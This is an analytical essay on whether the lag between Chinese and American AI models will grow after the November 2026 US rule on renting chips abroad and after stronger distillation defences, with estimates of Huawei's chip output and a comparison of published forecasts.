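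This would explain why Chinese models can be popular for routine work while companies still pay for American models on difficult projects. Chinese models are among the most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, but Epoch AI warns that most Claude users don't go through OpenRouter. Kimi K3's shorter lag on the Artificial Analysis index, which favours everyday usefulness, is also consistent with this explanation.

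Epoch AI suggests that some Chinese companies may be aiming for cheap models rather than the most capable ones. Cheap models can still help them catch up if the revenue makes up for using chips to serve users instead of for research.

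## Will the lag stay short as compute needs grow and access tightens?

The lag will probably grow from about half a year to between eight and twelve months by the end of 2027, because Chinese developers are losing much of their access to both rented American chips and the outputs of American models at the same time. That range is a judgement, since nobody has yet measured any effect of the lost access.

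If Chinese models keep up even after their developers lose access to rented chips and distilled text, neither can have done much to keep the lag short.

### The rule on overseas data centres

The Commerce Department's rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad took effect on 19 November 2026. The main requirements in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) are these:

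- Anyone supplying advanced American chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if they know that it will provide a lot of compute to companies with headquarters in China.
- A data centre that starts serving such companies later also needs a licence. Those that already did so have 90 days to get one, or until 17 February 2027.
- Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence in any case, because the risk of smuggling is higher there. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if they report what they do with the chips.

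"A lot of compute" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s. If each H100 did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them would need over four months for a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's and two and a half years for one the size of Kimi K3's.

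Data centres that share work count as one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A Chinese company could presumably still rent a few hundred chips from each of many unconnected data centres. That would help it serve customers but not train a large model.

The rule also exempts recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products, although Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) notes that the exemption covers only systems that don't generate content. This could weaken the rule, because a company such as ByteDance could move its recommender systems abroad and train models on the Nvidia chips this frees up in China.

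How much compute Chinese companies lose will depend on the licences, which officials will decide case by case. The rule may also be open to challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that the export regulations did not cover renting out computing capacity, and had asked Congress for a law to change that. The House passed a bill in January 2026, but by May the Senate had not. The bureau now says its 2023 rules already banned the practice, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

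Suppliers are already restricting access without waiting for a court to decide. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told its partners to stop delivering servers to four South-East Asian countries, and another report that Moonshot gave up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Ahmed cites Bloomberg's finding that the region now has more AI computing capacity than it can rent out. Smuggling may also become harder, since Nvidia announced on 30 November that it can track the location of its chips.

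### Stronger defences against distillation

In September 2026, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, compared with 16 million in February. The increase may reflect more distillation or better detection. In October, the company described stronger defences. American developers also hide more of their models' reasoning, which is the most useful part for training, and The Information reports that this is now a problem for DeepSeek.

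The defences against distillation seem to have had some effect on Moonshot. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that the defences had slowed its work and that it had started distilling Google's and Meta's models instead (relayed in etnet's *【ＡＩ】路透：智譜、月之暗面或推遲發布旗艦模型，因美設芯片限制及防蒸餾措施*, 2026). Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation.

If the report is right, Chinese labs will lose access to good teacher models only when every leading American company protects its models well. Even then, the labs will keep the text they have already collected. That text will become less useful as the best models improve, so the effect of losing access should build up over several releases.

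### What each change tests

The lag formula gives rough predictions for both changes, at the threefold rate of algorithmic progress:

| Loss | Expected increase in the lag | Where it should show first |
|---|---|---|
| All distillation from American models | 1.8–4.1 months, or 6.5 months if IFP is right | updates to existing models, from early 2027 |
| All rented chips, for the average lab | 1.3 months | new flagship models, from mid-2027 |
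| All rented chips, for a lab that rents half its compute | 3.1 months | new flagship models, from mid-2027 |

The 1.3-month figure follows from IFP's estimate that rented chips are nearly a quarter of China's compute supply. Losing a quarter of the compute would widen a 16-fold gap to about 21-fold. If China lost all access to both rented chips and distillation, the average lab's lag would grow from 6.5 months to between 10 and 12, or to 14 with IFP's figure for distillation. Some chips and some distilled text will still get through, so the lag should grow by less at first.

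Kyle Chan, quoted by Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, also expects the defences against distillation to hurt sooner than the chip rule. He reasons that the defences affect the post-training of intermediate releases, while the chip rule will mainly hit the large pretraining runs behind new flagships.

The division may be less clear than that. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that the share of compute OpenAI and Anthropic spend on pretraining will fall from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026, as post-training grows. If Chinese labs are moving the same way, losing rented chips will hurt their post-training as well.

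Chinese labs are losing access to rented chips and to distillation at the same time, so a longer lag alone won't show which loss caused it. Comparing labs could help. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Lin, says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other developers do, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. If rented chips were important, Moonshot should lose ground to DeepSeek. Comparing skills could also help. Knowledge of obscure facts depends mostly on pretraining, so a growing gap there would suggest that losing chips was the cause. A gap that grew only in coding by agents, a main target of the distillation campaigns, would suggest that losing distillation was the cause.

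It will take time to find out, because a backward-looking lag can't grow by more than one month per month. Even if Chinese progress had stopped completely on 19 November, the lag would have grown by less than a month and a half by the New Year.

### The first signs of delay

Most of what is known about delays comes from a single Reuters report of 26 November, which The Business Times ran as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Many outlets repeated the report without independently confirming it. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) points out that all the claims about delays come from insiders.

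Two people told Reuters that Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but was behind schedule. One of them blamed this partly on the defences against distillation. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the chip rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

The rule is very unlikely to have caused the original delay, since it took effect only on 19 November. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as Z.ai's current model, and a project that much larger could easily run late for ordinary reasons.

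Another person said that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute. The person estimated that Kimi K4 could be delayed until around mid-2027. A delay is plausible because The Information reported, according to KIberblick, that overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

But Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026, so a Kimi K4 in mid-2027 would fit the yearly schedule for full versions. The six-month interval counts K2.5, which came out in between. The lack of any major release in early 2027 would be a better sign of trouble.

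A longer release cycle would still increase a developer's average lag, because the lag grows by a month every month between releases. If Moonshot's new models are always five months behind on the day of release, its lag averages eight months over a six-month cycle and 11 months over a 12-month cycle. China's overall lag would grow less, because other labs would release models in the meantime.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later, according to Hindustan Times. Alibaba's head, Eddie Wu, said the company's compute shortage could get worse over the next two years. These on-the-record statements are better evidence than the leaks, but they are forecasts about two companies whose models are not currently China's best.

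Test scores don't settle the question either. The large gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 in late November is partly due to a change in the index, and both companies had developed those models before the rule could have had much effect.

In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the venture capitalist Bob Chen says Chinese developers are "worried" but not yet depressed. He calls the two measures a "total lockdown" in the short term. Companies that build applications on existing models have noticed little effect, since few of them train their own.

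### Pressures that do not depend on access

Three other developments could lengthen the lag even if the new restrictions failed completely.

The first is demand from users. MiniMax and Zhipu can spend a larger share of their compute budgets on research and development than Anthropic does, partly because they have fewer customers. If gaining customers reduced Chinese labs' share to Anthropic's 60%, the gap in research compute would return from 11-fold to 16-fold and add about 1.7 months to the expected lag. Agents that work for hours on one task make this more likely, because they use far more compute than a chatbot. A lab could turn customers away instead, but it would lose revenue.

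Revenue is the second problem, because it pays for the next generation of chips. Epoch AI estimates that six Chinese companies together earn a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which is a 30-fold difference per company on average. If the compute gap between labs grew from 16-fold to 30-fold to match, the expected lag would grow by almost three months.

The lag won't follow revenue exactly. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can pay for AI with profits from shopping, games and advertising. According to Hindustan Times, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai have no such businesses and need new models to attract investors. For these labs, a delayed model could reduce funding, leaving them with fewer chips and a longer delay for the next model.

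The third development is the use of AI in AI research. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that more compute already leads to better algorithms, because labs can run more experiments, and that this advantage will compound as models start to help build their successors. The labs with the best models and the most chips would then improve fastest.

Whether this lengthens the lag depends on how quickly the new algorithms spread. Suppose AI-assisted research raised American efficiency gains from threefold to sixfold a year, while Chinese labs stayed at threefold and couldn't copy any of the new algorithms. If compute grew fivefold a year on both sides, the lag would grow by almost two and a half months each year.

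If the algorithms did reach China after a few months, faster algorithmic progress could shorten the lag. With a 16-fold compute gap and a four-month delay in copying, the expected lag would be almost 14 months if efficiency grew at the ordinary rate of threefold a year, and just over nine months if it grew 30-fold, an extreme case. But the American models would be further ahead in capability in the 30-fold case, despite the shorter lag, because each month would bring much more progress.

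The AI Futures Project, which forecasts advanced AI, has tried to estimate how strong this feedback could be. In its model, even a thousandfold increase in the number of excellent researchers speeds up progress only 25-fold, because compute limits their experiments. That makes a sudden American breakaway less likely, but it also means China can't make up for missing chips with more researchers.

### Stockpiles and H200s

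Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times, and they will also be first in line for the best Chinese chips. The smaller labs, which include the makers of China's strongest open models, are worse off.

The H200 could replace part of the rented supply. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists the American conditions for selling it to China, including a cap on the computing power shipped there at half of what goes to American customers. Beijing is still the main obstacle, as it wants to help Chinese chipmakers. A large number of H200s are reportedly in storage in Hong Kong.

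Beijing's decision about who gets Nvidia's H200 chips could matter more than how many there are. IFP says Nvidia made 250,000 of them for China. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so they would replace a quarter of the roughly one million rented H100-equivalents. Spread across the country, they would shorten the lag by only about a week. If one lab got them all, it would have over 30 times as many chips as it would need for a 90-day training run the size of Kimi K3's.

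Moonshot is also looking for chips to rent in Europe. The American rule applies there too, so this will help only if the data centres get licences, stay below the threshold or don't know who their customers really are. A consultant quoted by Hindustan Times says middlemen may also be able to lease computing power in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

### Huawei's memory problem

In the long run, the length of the lag depends on whether China can make enough chips itself. Huawei plans to double the performance of its Ascend chips in each of the next two generations, up to the Ascend 970 in late 2028. Epoch AI expects most of this gain to come from putting more silicon into each chip, because the next manufacturing process from Huawei's supplier, SMIC, will fit only 20% more transistors into the same area. Nvidia is improving faster. Its best chips are now about seven times as fast on paper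 as Huawei's, and next year they should be 17.5 times as fast.

For now, Huawei's biggest problem is memory. Its stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory should run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, only 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half use slower memory, which makes them suitable mainly for reading users' prompts. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has begun producing a more modern type, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

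These are Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute Huawei could make in a year:

| Year and source of memory | Huawei (H100-equivalents) | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | under 4% |
| 2028, Chinese memory only | about 1 million | about 1% |
| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled memory | about 11 million | about 11% |
| 2030, optimistic Chinese production | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's output in 2028 |

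Huawei's entire output for 2026 is therefore slightly less than the compute China rents abroad. That output could in theory replace nearly all of the rented compute once, but China also needs much more compute every year to keep up with American growth.

About a million of the 4.6 million H100-equivalents in IFP's total are abroad. A rough calculation assumes that Chinese organisations lose that million, add 1.3 million Chinese-made H100-equivalents a year and get nothing else, while American compute triples every year. At the threefold rate of algorithmic progress, the lag would then grow from 6.5 months to about 12 after one year and 17 after two. This is close to a worst case, because it assumes no new smuggling, no H200s and no licences.

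Training on Huawei chips is also difficult. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on them, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. It is now reportedly training its next flagship on Huawei chips, and Alibaba is using its own chips for the next Qwen models. Epoch AI thinks heavier use of Huawei chips could improve Huawei's software quickly, because the labs will find faults and help fix them. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

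UBS, a bank, expects Chinese chipmakers to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But that share would also rise if foreign chips stopped arriving, so the increase would not necessarily ease China's compute shortage.

### New efficiency gains and American pauses

Better methods could make up for some of the missing compute. Z.ai claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4, released in November with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. If that were true and training compute fell in proportion, the design would cut the compute needed by a factor of about three to four and shorten the lag by five to six months. That gain would last only until American labs adopted the design.

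American developers might also slow down. Dario Amodei argued in September that they should pace their progress for safety, but by no more than their lead over China allows. Qian objects that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough, so the advice to "get ahead first" could postpone a slowdown forever.

A pause would take time to show in the usual figures. If American labs stopped improving their models for three months, Chinese labs would be three months closer to matching them by the end of the pause. But the backward-looking lag would stay at six months until Chinese models reached the level American models had when the pause began. That would happen about six months after the pause began, and the lag would then fall to three months. The fall would be smaller if Chinese labs depend on new American models for ideas and training data, because a pause would slow them as well.

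### Comparing the forecasts

The published forecasts differ mainly in what they assume about access to compute:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Main assumptions | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2026) | 12–24 months in 2028, or a few months if policy doesn't change | the US stops smuggling, overseas rental and distillation | competes with Chinese labs and lobbies for these measures |
| AI Futures Project | 3–6 months through 2028 | China concentrates its compute, algorithms leak, enforcement stays weak | wants stricter enforcement of chip controls |
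| Epoch AI | Huawei at about 1% of Nvidia's output in 2028 | Huawei uses only Chinese memory | none obvious |
| Ahmed (November 2026) | up to 9 months | stronger defences limit distillation further | none obvious |
| Tang Jie, Z.ai (June 2026) | a Chinese model equal to Claude Fable before early 2027 | not stated | runs a lab that depends on investors |

Anthropic's lower figure is plausible. At today's 16-fold compute gap, a Chinese lab with no special advantages would be about 12 months behind. A 24-month lag would require a gap of about 225-fold at the same rates of progress. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China. The current gap between the countries is sevenfold, so this would add only about two months to the lag. Reaching the upper end of Anthropic's range would therefore require something beyond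 tighter controls, such as American research that speeds itself up and stays secret.

The AI Futures Project forecasts a short lag for a different reason. It expected China to start gathering most of its compute into one national project in 2026. That national project would then have 10% of the world's compute, compared with 15–20% for the leading American company. For that gap, the lag formula would give a lag of only two to three months. But China's compute is still spread over many competing companies, and the forecast relies on data from 2024 and 2025. The AI Futures Project expects a larger American lead if China doesn't concentrate its compute.

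Epoch AI's forecast is about chips and doesn't give a lag for models. Ahmed gives no method for the nine-month figure, but it is within the range that the formula gives for a partial loss of distillation and rented chips. Chan gives no number but also expects the gap to widen in the near term.

Tang's forecast will be the first to be tested. In June, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Fable in early 2027, and Tang replied that it "won't take that long". His forecast was not far from the trend that scaling01 measured before the new restrictions, which pointed to a Chinese match for Mythos Preview, a similar model, around March 2027. But in January Tang had said that the gap might be widening, and the Z.ai model most likely to prove his June forecast right is now late.
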